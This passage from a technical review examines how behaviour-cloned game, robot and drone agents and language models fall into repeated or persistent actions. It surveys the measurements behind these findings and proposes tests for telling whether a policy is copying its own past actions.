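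They regard expressive policies that choose one step at a time as the vulnerable kind. But in Cowling's results, Diffusion Policy froze even though it plans a sequence of movements. Choosing one step at a time may make freezing easier, but policies can evidently freeze without it.

Cowling's comparison remains the better evidence that pauses in the data cause freezing, because it counts frozen trials before and after the pauses were removed. The Minecraft result is better evidence of amplification, because it compares the share of idling by players and by agents. Neither concerns a rare action, and idling leaves the next picture unchanged, while a stray key press usually changes it.

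### Rare keys in Counter-Strike

Shooting games contain rare key presses. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent on 95 hours of play that they recorded by watching public servers, and then on about three hours of play by one strong player. The agent outscored the game's built-in opponents at medium difficulty and did roughly as well as a casual human player.

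Pearce and Zhu made three choices that bear on habits. The agent received images but no past actions. They removed periods in which a player didn't move, but don't report how common these periods were or how the agent performed without this step. For movement keys and the mouse, the agent took the most likely option, because sampling from the network's probabilities made it jerk about. It did sample for reloading, jumping and firing, because the network seldom gave these actions a probability above one half.

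That second rule illustrates the theoretical point about rare actions. Suppose that the right moment to reload lasts one second, and that the network gives reloading a probability of 10 percent at each of the 16 steps in that second. An agent that samples from these probabilities has an 81 percent chance of pressing the key at least once, while an agent that always takes the likelier option will never press it. The risk here was that the rare action would disappear, and Pearce and Zhu judged that the agent chose sensible moments to reload. They didn't count its presses or compare them with the players', so we don't know how often it pressed the key or for how long.

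One version of the agent received several recent frames at once, because it needed more than one to sense movement. This worked well when the agent stood in one place and practised its aim, but it often got stuck in doors and corners when it had to find its way around a map. Adding a recurrent layer largely fixed this.

Pearce and Zhu found that a recurrent network improved their agent, which doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which more history means more copying. Wen, Lin and colleagues had found that one made several simulated robots worse. The stacked frames may have shown Pearce and Zhu's agent too plainly that it was standing still, or they may just have been a poor way to represent a corner. Pearce and Zhu give no count of stuck episodes for either version. Removing motionless periods could also have removed examples of a player who pauses and then walks off. The final agent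 still reached a position it couldn't leave about once every ten minutes.

### A Quake agent that locked its own keys

The closest case to a key that stays down comes from Malyshau (2026), who, in *Cortex*, trained an agent to play the 1996 shooter Quake from 6,849 recordings of people playing, about 475 hours. Ten times a second, the agent receives four frames spanning 300 milliseconds and gives each of 33 keys and three mouse buttons a probability of being down. It then samples the state of each key and button separately. The standard version receives no past actions as input.

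Malyshau also tried giving the network the keys held at the previous step. This helped offline, because the keys held a tenth of a second ago predict the current keys very well. In play, it caused what Malyshau calls "self-lock". Hiding the previous keys from the network half the time reduced this problem. The table compares that version with two batches of the standard one. Each batch has 20 episodes of two simulated minutes on the game's first level, and the route score is the furthest of 15 landmarks (numbered 0 to 14) that the agent came near.

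| | Standard, first batch | Standard, second batch | Previous keys, hidden half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median route score | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Reached the gate descent | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Episodes with a kill | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Episodes ending in death | 15 | 18 | 16 |

The version with previous keys falls between the two batches of the standard agent on route score and deaths. The other differences are one or two episodes in twenty, which could easily be chance. So the extra input did not clearly help the agent, and it did no clear harm once Malyshau hid it half the time.

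Malyshau gives no numbers for the self-lock. The name suggests a fault of duration, in which a key stays down because it was already down, but Malyshau reports neither how long the presses lasted nor how often they began. The size of the reduction is also unknown, because the results have no row for an agent that always received its previous keys. It is also unclear which keys locked. If it was mostly the key for walking forward, the action that persisted was common and necessary, and the result would be little evidence about rare actions.

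Malyshau blames a shortcut, which fits the pattern in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, but other features of the set-up could also have contributed. The agent draws its keys separately, so it can hold combinations that no player ever held, and Malyshau notes that it sometimes does. When such a combination is fed back as the previous state, the network receives an input that never occurred in the recordings, and its release rates could be anything. The recordings also presumably come from players with different styles. An agent that has just held an unusual key might treat this as evidence that it is imitating someone who holds that key often, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The published results don't show which of these possibilities is responsible.

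The experiment has further limitations, most of which Malyshau acknowledges. The final version came out of repeated trials on this one level, and many of the smaller comparisons rest on four episodes. In one of those comparisons, giving the network eight frames instead of four raised its offline score from 0.588 to 0.597, but the final version reached landmarks 5, 4, 2 and 4, compared with 6, 4, 4 and 7 for the standard agent. Malyshau also limits the finding about previous keys to this simple way of supplying them, since P2P, another game agent, trains with its past actions and with recordings of people correcting its mistakes. In five episodes on the same level, P2P's released model stood still for up to 34.5 seconds at a stretch, but it differs from Cortex in so many respects that these episodes don't show whether its use of past actions was the cause.

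Without previous keys, the standard agent never stood still for more than 3.9 seconds in 40 episodes, but videos repeatedly show it fixed on a nearby wall or on water. It never finished the level, and it died in 33 of the 40 episodes. An agent facing a wall sees much the same image from one step to the next, so the image could keep prompting the same behaviour, as it did with the frozen arms. Malyshau also suggests a simpler cause. The recordings include players turning away from similar-looking walls, but some turn left and others right.

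## Measurements on language models that repeat themselves

Habits are easier to measure in text than in a game. The text contains a complete record of a language model's previous outputs, and a researcher can write any history by hand and read off the probability of each possible next token.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. Training minimises the same average of −log π as behaviour cloning, with the people who wrote the text as demonstrators and their next token as the action. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again, so its own output becomes part of its input. Some models learn from another model's answers instead of human text. Engineers call this distillation, with the demonstrator as the teacher and the learner as the student.

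A language model differs from a driving or game agent because the text is its whole environment. When a player presses the door button, the door opens, which is the cue to let go, but when a model writes a sentence, the only change is that the text now includes it. Engineers also can't fix the habit by withholding the earlier words, as they could with the brake light, because a writer's next word depends on them. However, camera errors can't be the cause of a loop in text.

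### Always taking the likeliest word

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if the same phrase occurred at least three times at its end.

| How the model picked each token | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 73.66% |
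| Beam search, which compares 16 partial continuations | 28.94% |
| Sampling among the 40 likeliest, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from the full probabilities | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

When GPT-2 sampled from its full probabilities, it looped about as often as people do, in roughly 11 of 5,000 passages compared with 14 for human text. The habit therefore came from the rule for picking tokens, as the earlier temperature calculation suggests. But this doesn't prove that GPT-2 had learned when to stop repeating, because Holtzman and colleagues found that full sampling also picks too many unlikely words, which makes the text incoherent, and one stray word can be enough to break a loop.

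### How one repeat leads to the next

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, in which only 0.02 percent of sentences repeat the one before. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one another 100 times in a row. For every copy, they recorded the probability the model gave each token.

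After the sentence had appeared once, more than 90 percent of its tokens were more probable when it was repeated. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. So did the share of tokens that were both the model's top choice and more probable than in the first copy. The probability rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which are the sentences a model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

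The result is controlled because Xu and colleagues wrote the repeats themselves. When a model writes the loop, the sentence might recur only because something earlier in the text keeps making it likely.

The release rate here falls with every repeat, whereas the model key's stayed the same however long the key had been down. Suppose a loop has a 20 percent chance of ending at first, and this chance halves with each repeat. About 65 percent of loops would then never end, whereas at a constant 20 percent every loop would eventually end. Because of the ceiling, the real chance of leaving does not fall to zero, so a model that samples should get out eventually. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 90 percent, sampling reproduces the whole sentence only 12 percent of the time, while always choosing the most likely token reproduces it every time.

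Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words before. This is often right, for example with names. Another reason may be that a sentence that has already appeared three times in a row is likely to appear a fourth time, because the text is probably a chorus or a broken web page. A model that applies this inference to its own output makes the mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output, which is consistent with both explanations. Repetition in the output fell considerably when they made the network ignore some of the repeated words during training.

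### Students that loop more than their teacher

Severe looping has returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these models on the 60 problems from a school mathematics contest in 2024 and 2025. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Two of the models, OpenThinker3-1.5B and OpenThinker3-7B, had learned from the answers of QwQ-32B (the numbers before "B" give the size in billions of parameters). When each model always chose the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of responses, OpenThinker3-7B in 10 percent, and QwQ-32B in 4 percent.

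This is a measured case of amplification, since the students and the teacher worked on the same problems and picked tokens by the same rule. The evidence is stronger for the smaller student. A model that always picks the most likely token gives nearly the same response each time, so the percentages amount to about 18, 6 and 2 or 3 problems out of 60. Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern on a set of 198 science questions. But the students are also much smaller than their teacher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of size. At higher temperatures, looping largely disappeared in both the students and the teacher, although the students still wrote longer responses.

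Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher. They also let the teacher take over from the small student partway through a response. In one case, the student looped in all five continuations from the same point and the teacher looped in none. In another case, the student had already repeated the same mistake several times before the teacher took over, and the teacher got stuck every time too.

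Those examples are hand-picked, but *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. When a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, continued its student's text from 200 tokens after the repetition began, it kept up the pattern in 93 percent of cases. Repetition that is well under way can therefore keep either model in a loop, and the two seem to differ mostly in how easily they start one.

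In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Contrary to other findings on size, they found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. Their figures for one family of models suggest part of the reason.

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements | Total |
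|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

In this family, larger models repeated statements less and digits more, but neither trend is visible in the total. Loops of digits were also common in models without reasoning training, and these loops persisted at temperature 1. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 15 percent of responses, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B. Distillation evidently doesn't always increase looping, though this comparison doesn't include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

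### Two ways to get stuck on a map

To see how errors in learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task. A start point is one step from a hub, five paths lead out from the hub, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives a list of the connections and has to write a route from the start to the goal. It learned from walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

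At the hub, the right path is hard to learn. A network that can't tell the five paths apart does best by giving each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. The jump back is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, so it is the most likely step. More generally, if demonstrators take an easy action with probability p, and the learner can't tell which of n other actions is the right one, the easy action is the most likely one whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. A network with 85 million parameters did go back and forth between start and hub when it always took the most likely step. It reached the goal in 5.48 percent of runs, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. Shorter paths made the choice at the hub learnable, and the loops disappeared.

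This loop doesn't require the network to copy its past actions, since a rule that used only the present position would loop in the same way. The loop still amplifies an action from the demonstrations, and weaker learners amplify it more. On the map with shorter paths, a network with twelve layers never looped, one with two layers jumped back from the hub about 10 times per run, and one with a single layer did so about 53 times. With each run weighted equally, their average probabilities of jumping at the hub were 0.29, 0.36 and 0.53, compared with 0.3 in the demonstrations.

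In another version, the demonstrators chose among the five paths at random and returned to the start after a wrong one. The trained network gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors persisted from visit to visit. When it always took the most likely step, it entered its most frequent path about 12 times per run on average and reached the goal in only 44 percent of runs. The most likely path stayed the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits. Copying the last choice can't fully explain this, because the second most likely path, which the network never chose, also stayed the same on 60 percent of them.

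Sampling nearly fixed the second fault, raising success to about 99 percent, but only partly fixed the first. In a variant where the demonstrators sometimes tried wrong paths, routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it breaks up loops without correcting the learned probabilities.

### A rare loop planted in the demonstrations

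In a further experiment, Pipis and colleagues came close to the direct test that seems to be missing for game and robot agents. They replaced 0.1 percent of the demonstrations with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the hub. Without these walks, the network's probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 or drifted downward as the jumps accumulated. With them, it rose towards 1 in most runs. In the version without wrong paths, at temperature 0.2, adding the walks raised the average number of jumps per run from 6.16 to 33.52 and lowered the success rate from 19.83 to 9.95 percent.

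A perfect predictor would show much the same rise, for the same reason as in the example of the habitual presser. An ordinary walk makes one round trip between start and hub with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a planted walk always makes it. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is planted, which start at 1 to 999, by almost five. After five round trips, the chance that the walk is planted is 71 percent, and the chance of another jump is 80 percent.

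Jumps were common in the demonstrations and only the unbroken series of jumps was rare, so the experiment mainly concerns how long an action lasts. It also compares only two levels. In the version with random paths, Pipis and colleagues planted loops in 1 percent of the demonstrations. When the network always took the most likely step, its average probability for the path it visited most rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. At temperature 0.2, however, looping increased only slightly, because sampling usually broke the series before the probability built up. The habit learned from the planted loops did serious harm only where the network already tended to start loops.

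### Attention heads that continue a pattern

Language models of this kind contain many attention heads, components that weigh the earlier tokens at each step and pass on information from some of them. An induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Ahab", an induction head makes "Ahab" more likely the next time "Captain" appears. It would also help the model continue any sentence it has begun to repeat.

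Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the openly available Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences. When the models always chose the most likely token, they repeated themselves in 82 percent of cases. Mahaut and Franzon then produced the same loops deliberately, by writing the repeated sequence twice in the prompt, and estimated how much each attention head contributed. Two heads favoured repetition in both conditions. In the spontaneous loops, these heads reached full strength only after the text contained two copies of the sequence, while many other heads contributed a little from the start. Pattern-copying heads may therefore take over a loop that something else started.

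*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a test that switched heads off at the onset of a repetition to see what would happen without them, which estimated contributions don't show. Repetitive output dropped sharply without the 3 percent of heads that best fitted the description of an induction head. Removing more of these heads brought some of the repetition back, and removing random heads also reduced repetition to some extent. So induction heads probably contribute, but they aren't the only cause. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and others hold that induction heads come to dominate the output and suppress the other heads. That account doesn't easily explain why some repetition returned when more induction heads were removed, although removing many heads may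 damage a network in other ways.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes a related experiment that changed features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. Strengthening certain "repetition features" made the text more repetitive, while strengthening the same number of ordinary features made no significant difference. This control is not fully independent, because the experimenters had found the repetition features by strengthening each feature and seeing which ones caused repetition. The relationship between such components and induction heads is also unclear. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports that individual neurons linked to repetition lie in some of the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but finds no strong match in Pythia or LLaMA.

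### Agents that repeat a command

An agent that uses tools writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the text before the agent writes again. Tool use restores an environment that can respond, and it leaves every past command in the agent's input.

Language-model agents often repeat themselves. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. An agent called Jev did this in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks and failed 30 of those 44. It also did this in 51 of 100 cooking tasks and failed 44 of those 51. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made an identical call on at least three consecutive turns in 12.4 percent of samples. The same paper includes an anecdote about an agent that tried to give up and then repeated, in the same words,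 that it was giving up. The counts are observations without a control. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between action loops and success, but failure may cause loops as well as result from them.

An agent may also repeat a command without copying it. If the command changed nothing, the agent faces nearly the same problem as before and may work out the same answer again, as the small network did at the hub.

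In *DeLoop* (2026), blocking repeated calls did not make Qwen3-8B propose them in fewer tasks. In 69.8 percent of tasks, the model proposed a call it had already made. The figure was 71.3 percent when a program refused such calls and returned the earlier result. A refused call adds only the old result and a record of the attempt to the agent's input, so the input hardly changes.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test. It built snapshots from real runs in which agents had already repeated an action several times, such as clicking one button, and tested whether an agent given that history would repeat the action again, in the extreme case for a seventh time. Some agents did so without mentioning the earlier attempts. But the snapshots come from situations in which an agent had already got stuck, so the page could explain a seventh click as well as the six earlier clicks could.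 Separating the two would require giving the agent the same page and task with the repeated clicks removed from its history.

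## Tests of what a trained policy responds to

MIRAGE-Bench does not compare an agent's actions on the same page with different histories, but that comparison is the general form of test for any policy that may be repeating itself. It is meant to show whether the policy acts because the demonstrator's reason is present or because it acted that way a moment ago. It is rarely possible to tell from recordings alone, because the two nearly always occur together, as they did for the brake light. A test has to change one while keeping the other fixed, and measure which one the policy's action follows.

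### A braking score for small networks

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) developed P2P, a game agent that receives its own past actions. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, they began with a toy problem, training small networks to brake in an imaginary car. At each step, a network received five numbers. One showed whether an obstacle was ahead, one showed whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three were random noise. The demonstrator braked whenever there was an obstacle and ignored everything else. Obstacles stayed for several steps, so the light was usually on when the demonstrator braked.

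To score a network, Yue and colleagues gave it the two cases in which the obstacle and the light disagree:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

The score is large and positive, with no upper limit, for a policy that brakes for the obstacle and ignores the light, and negative for one that follows the light. A policy that learned only how often braking coincided with the light in the invented hour of driving would score about −6.

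The two probabilities in c correspond to different faults. The first is the onset rate when there is a reason to brake, and the second is the chance of holding the brake after the reason has gone, or one minus the release rate. Because c is a difference of logarithms, a policy with probabilities of 90 and 9 percent gets the same score, 2.3, as one with 1 and 0.1 percent, although the latter hardly ever brakes for an obstacle. The score is therefore more useful when reported with both probabilities.

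All the non-linear networks learned an approximately correct rule, and the deeper ones learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the problem. This is odd because the usual −log π loss has no poor local minima for a linear network to get stuck in. The network may have been learning very slowly.

The toy problem is also easier than a real game. The obstacle predicts braking perfectly, while the light is wrong whenever an obstacle appears or disappears, so the correct rule has the lowest loss. Spencer and colleagues would call this the easy regime, where enough data and training should remove the fault. In a real game, a player's reason for pressing a key is harder to recognise and seldom predicts the press perfectly.

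### Swapping the frames but not the keys

P2P plays a range of 3D games from the screen image, choosing keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. Its history covers 200 steps, or ten seconds. Yue and colleagues kept past actions in the input because with them the agent held a key for several frames before switching, as people do. On their project page, they compare videos of the agent with and without past actions, and describe the version without them as acting continuously, without human-like pauses.

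No one can list every reason a player might have for pressing a key, so Yue and colleagues used a cruder test at this scale. They took recorded sequences and replaced each frame, with probability one half, with a frame from a different scene in the same game. They left the recorded actions unchanged. They then compared the policy's output before and after the swap, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

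KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability the policy gave to action a with the original frames, and Q(a) is its probability with the swapped ones. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a swap lowers the probability of a key press from 10 to 5 percent, the divergence is 0.021. Yue and colleagues divided each of 32 sequences into ten equal parts and added up the divergences at the end of each part. They call the total the causality score.

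The researchers applied the test to models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 million frames, or about 7,000 hours of play. For each combination of model and dataset, they used the version with the lowest test loss. The score rose with model size and with the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

Choosing the version of each model with the lowest test loss could explain that exception. The score kept rising throughout training, but a large model starts to overfit a small dataset early, so its test loss is lowest while its score is still low. The same effect could account for part of the main trend, because a model with more data can train for longer before its test loss stops improving. The trend also doesn't show that the benefit of depth in the toy problem carries over to these models, because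 the 300-million-parameter model has 20 layers and the 600-million-parameter model has only 9.

### What a higher causality score means

A high score shows that the policy relies on the images, but not that it relies on the right part of them. A policy that reacted to the ammunition counter or the colour of the walls would also change its output when half of its frames came from elsewhere. The score also rises during overfitting, because a network that has started to memorise its training frames depends on the images more, even though it generalises less. Yue and colleagues recommend considering the score together with the test loss.

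The images can also contain the misleading cue, as they did for Cowling's frozen arm. A policy that inferred its last movement from successive frames and repeated it would still get a high score, because the swap removes that information along with everything else in the images.

The score is particularly insensitive to rare keys. If a swap halves the probability of a press, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the divergence is about 0.0002. The scores Yue and colleagues plot over training range from about 0.006 to 0.014, so even a large change in how the policy treats one rare key would be hard to see among changes in walking and aiming.

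The causality score comes from recordings, where the agent never acts. The closest evidence from live play comes from evaluators who counted faults in videos without knowing which model was playing. One category was behaviour unlike a person's, such as repeating loops or moving backwards. The published counts, summed over 18 runs of DOOM and Quake per model, give 1.7 such faults per 100 seconds for the smallest model, then 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 as size increases. This is the direction the causality score would suggest, but there were only 16 faults for the smallest model and 9 for the largest, and the category isn't limited to repetition.

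Yue and colleagues tested a rare but necessary action in a Quake maze, where the player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. They ran each model five times from the same point without any instruction, and five times with the text instruction "press the red button". On the project page, they report success rates of about 20 percent without the instruction and 80 percent with it, which corresponds to one and four successes in five runs. If the instruction made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five. But all four model sizes improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

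Yue and colleagues suggest that the press is hard to learn because many players pressed a button while turning round, so it barely stood out from the rest of the movement. The agent had evidently learned how to press, since it did so when instructed, but it had not learned to press whenever the maze required it. Swapping past actions or counting long presses would not have revealed this failure.

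### A drone that repeats its last command

The frame swap would be more informative alongside the opposite swap, which keeps the frames fixed and changes the past action. Lee (2026) ran both in *Aero-VPA* on a policy that flies a simulated drone through forests. The policy receives a camera image with depth, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, the drone's measured motion, and the last velocity command it sent. It outputs the next 16 commands, covering about a third of a second. The demonstrator was a planner with access to the position of every tree, and the recordings totaled about 5.5 million frames.

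In offline tests on 5,000 frames kept out of training, the cloned policy's median error in predicting the next command was only 0.02 metres per second, or 0.04 for a version that didn't receive the previous command. In closed loop, however, neither version completed any of its 60 missions. The version with all inputs crashed in about half of its missions and ran out of time in the rest.

In the swap test, Lee replaced one of the policy's inputs with its value from another frame, the donor frame, and measured how much the policy's next command changed. The demonstrator's commands in the two frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second. Swapping the previous command changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second and brought it within 0.31 of the demonstrator's command in the donor frame. Swapping the image or the waypoint changed the output by 0.01. The policy was mostly continuing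 the previous command given in its input.

The image's effect may look small partly because the test measured only the first of the 16 commands. A demonstrator that flies smoothly changes its speed very little in one step, so even a good policy given a new waypoint might respond mainly in the later commands. Repeating the test on the sixteenth command would settle this. But given the 60 failed missions, it is unlikely that the test missed a good response.

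Lee then tried several remedies. One was DAgger, with the planner supplying the labels and 201 training missions in each round. Three others removed inputs or hid them some of the time. Another gave more weight to frames where the demonstrator's command changed. A frame where repeating the last command would be wrong by 0.5 metres per second counted six times as much as one with no change. The middle columns of the table give the median change in output, in metres per second, from swapping each input on the demonstrator's frames.

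| Training | Last command swapped | Measured velocity swapped | Image swapped | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all inputs | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0 of 60 |
| Cloning, no last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0 of 60 |
| One round of DAgger | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 38 of 180 |
| Two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 23 of 180 |
| Three rounds, no last command | – | 1.10 | not measured | 20 of 180 |
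| Three rounds, no last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 24 of 180 |
| Three rounds, both hidden in half of the frames | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 28 of 180 |
| Three rounds, more weight on changes | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 28 of 180 |

When Lee removed the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity. When Lee removed both inputs, the policy responded to the image but no longer predicted the demonstrator well; its median error was 0.31. Some information about the last command still got through because another part of the system used it to forecast the next image. Hiding the inputs half the time, or putting more weight on changes, did little to reduce the copying.

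DAgger produced the first successes, but later rounds didn't help. The share of missions completed during training rose from 74 to 94 percent over the rounds, but the planner took over whenever a safety rule fired and flew about a third of the time or more. When the policy flew alone, its results were best after the first round and then declined, so testing it without the planner is essential.

The table also gives a reason not to read too much into a swap test. After one round of DAgger, the policy depended on the last command at least as much as the cloned policy did, yet it completed more missions than any other version. The policy that copied the last command least completed 13 percent of its missions. Dependence on the last command may have caused many of the crashes, but the degree of dependence did not predict which version would fly best.

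The result also depends on where the tester gets the frames. Swapping the image changed the first-round policy's output by a median of only 0.02 metres per second on the demonstrator's frames. On frames from situations the policy had reached itself, the median change was 0.17, and the change was 1.41 in the most sensitive tenth. The policy did use its camera when it got into trouble, but not well enough, because its commands pointed more than 45 degrees away from the planner's in about a quarter of those frames.

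Other faults contributed to the crashes. Of 25 collisions that Lee traced, 12 were with trunks beside the drone, outside the camera's 73-degree view. A separate safety program, which remembered recent depth readings and corrected the policy's commands, raised the best policy's success rate from 21 to 52 percent. The policy then received the corrected command as its last command. Lee considered whether policies that copy their last command gained by continuing each correction, but the versions that didn't receive the last command gained about as much.

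*Aero-VPA*, a preprint by a single author at a company, reports only one training run for each recipe, so differences between the recipes could be due to chance. The contrast between 0.85 and 0.01 is much too large for that to be a concern, but the ranking of the remedies is uncertain. The recordings behind the swap tests are not public.

### Checks that need only recordings

The easiest check is to compare the policy's error with that of a rule that always repeats the last action. In Lee's recordings, the demonstrator's next command was typically within about 0.02 metres per second of the last one. The rule therefore matched the cloned policy's error, so the policy's low error was no evidence that it had learned anything beyond repeating the last action. A policy that beats the rule has learned something more, although it may still repeat the last action most of the time.

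Scoring the frames where the action changes also helps, because the repeating rule is wrong only on those frames. An hour from the player of the model key has about 72 of them, half where presses begin and half where they end. Suppose one policy has learned the average onset rate of 0.1 percent but ignores the doors, while another gives a press a 30 percent probability at a closed door. On the 36 frames where presses begin, the first policy's average loss is 6.9 and the second's is 1.2. Averaging over all frames would largely hide this difference. The frames where presses end need a separate score, because a policy that starts presses at the right time can still release them at the wrong time.

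If the tester scores only the 36 frames where the action changes, a policy that gives a press a probability of 30 percent on every frame would do as well as one that does so only at closed doors. The tester therefore also needs frames without a closed door, to count false starts. A press a few frames early should not count as an error, because people don't react at exactly the same moment every time.

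A third check trains a second network, called a probe, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. In the simulated-robot experiments of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, the probe also received the demonstrator's next action. A good policy needs whatever the previous action reveals about the next one, so the surplus is only what the features reveal about the previous action beyond what the next action already does. A swap test is better evidence that the policy uses this surplus.

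### Setting the starting state

All these checks assume that the tester already suspects the previous action of misleading the policy. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a way to find misleading inputs without that suspicion, a reward or further questions to the demonstrator. The method requires control over how a run begins, which engineers usually have.

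In the middle of a recording, almost everything is correlated because it shares a past, but the first step has no past. If an engineer draws the starting state at random, a feature of the first image can be a reason for the demonstrator's actions only if some part of that state affects both the feature and what the demonstrator does in the next few steps. The method tests each feature for statistical dependence with those actions and hides the features for which it finds none.

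For the car, this would mean recording many short drives that begin with a pedestrian at a random place. The pedestrian's position affects both the image and the braking that follows. The brake light in the first image doesn't depend on that position, so the method hides it from the learner.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and given enough runs, the method almost surely never hides an input that the demonstrator used, though it can fail to hide a useless one. They tested it on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. A coloured square or a moving dot in the corner of each image showed the previous action. In both tasks, the policy with some features hidden did much better than plain behaviour cloning. In CartPole it came close to a policy trained on images with the corner painted over, but in Reacher a gap remained, which they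 attribute to features that mixed the dot with other things.

The main practical limit is that the method first has to split each image into separate features. It also assumes that the demonstrator reacts only to the state of the world. A player who keeps a key pressed partly because it is already pressed breaks this assumption. At the first step, the previous action would look irrelevant, and the method would hide an input that belongs in the rule.

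This tests the demonstrator and shows which inputs a policy should use. To learn which inputs a trained policy actually uses, a tester can apply the same idea to the agent by starting it in a chosen situation with a chosen previous action.

### A protocol for one rare key

Suppose a game agent acts ten times a second and has learned to press a key that opens doors. The players in its recordings, like the model player, press the key for half a second about every 100 seconds. The protocol below would show whether the agent has turned the press into a habit and, if so, what kind.

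Removing recordings with faulty keys before testing prevents false alarms, since a stuck key would distort the comparison. Yue and colleagues flagged recordings in which one key was down for more than 60 percent of the frames. Checking that live images match recorded ones also prevents false alarms. Yue and colleagues' recordings had been compressed as video, while the live game images had not, and their training and playing programs shrank images in slightly different ways. People couldn't see the difference in resizing, but both mismatches contributed to the gap between good offline results and poor play. The tests should also use the same sampling temperature as play, because temperature changes how long presses last.

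One test compares the agent's key presses with those in the players' recordings. The tester runs the agent and measures the share of closed doors at which it starts a press, the number of presses per hour it starts elsewhere, the average length of a press, and the time from a door opening to the key's release. The tester then compares these figures with the same four from comparable places in the recordings. An hour of normal play is enough to estimate the average press length to within about 17 percent, and ten hours to within about 5 percent.

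If all four figures match, the tester can rule out amplification in the places tested. If only the lengths are too great, the onset rate is probably right and the release rate too low. But the comparison doesn't show what caused a mismatch. A key might stay down because the agent is copying its own previous actions or because it can't see that the door has opened.

**Forcing a press and timing its release.** The tester saves the game when the key is up and no door is near, then loads it twice. One copy runs normally. In the other, the tester holds the key down for half a second before the policy takes over. If the policy has a 20 percent chance of releasing the key at each step, the key would still be down after ten steps in about 4 of 40 trials. At 1 percent, it would still be down in about 36. Forty forced presses take a few minutes, compared with more than an hour for forty natural ones.

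A player would probably release a stray key sooner than a useful one, so the best comparison is a person who takes over the controls with the key already pressed.

After a tester forces a key press, the policy can keep pressing the key either because its input records the press or because the press changed the image. To isolate the effect of the record, the tester shows the key as pressed in the policy's record of past actions without pressing it in the game. To isolate the effect of the image, the tester presses the key in the game but shows it as up in the record. An agent that doesn't receive past actions as input, such as the standard version of Cortex, needs only the second test.

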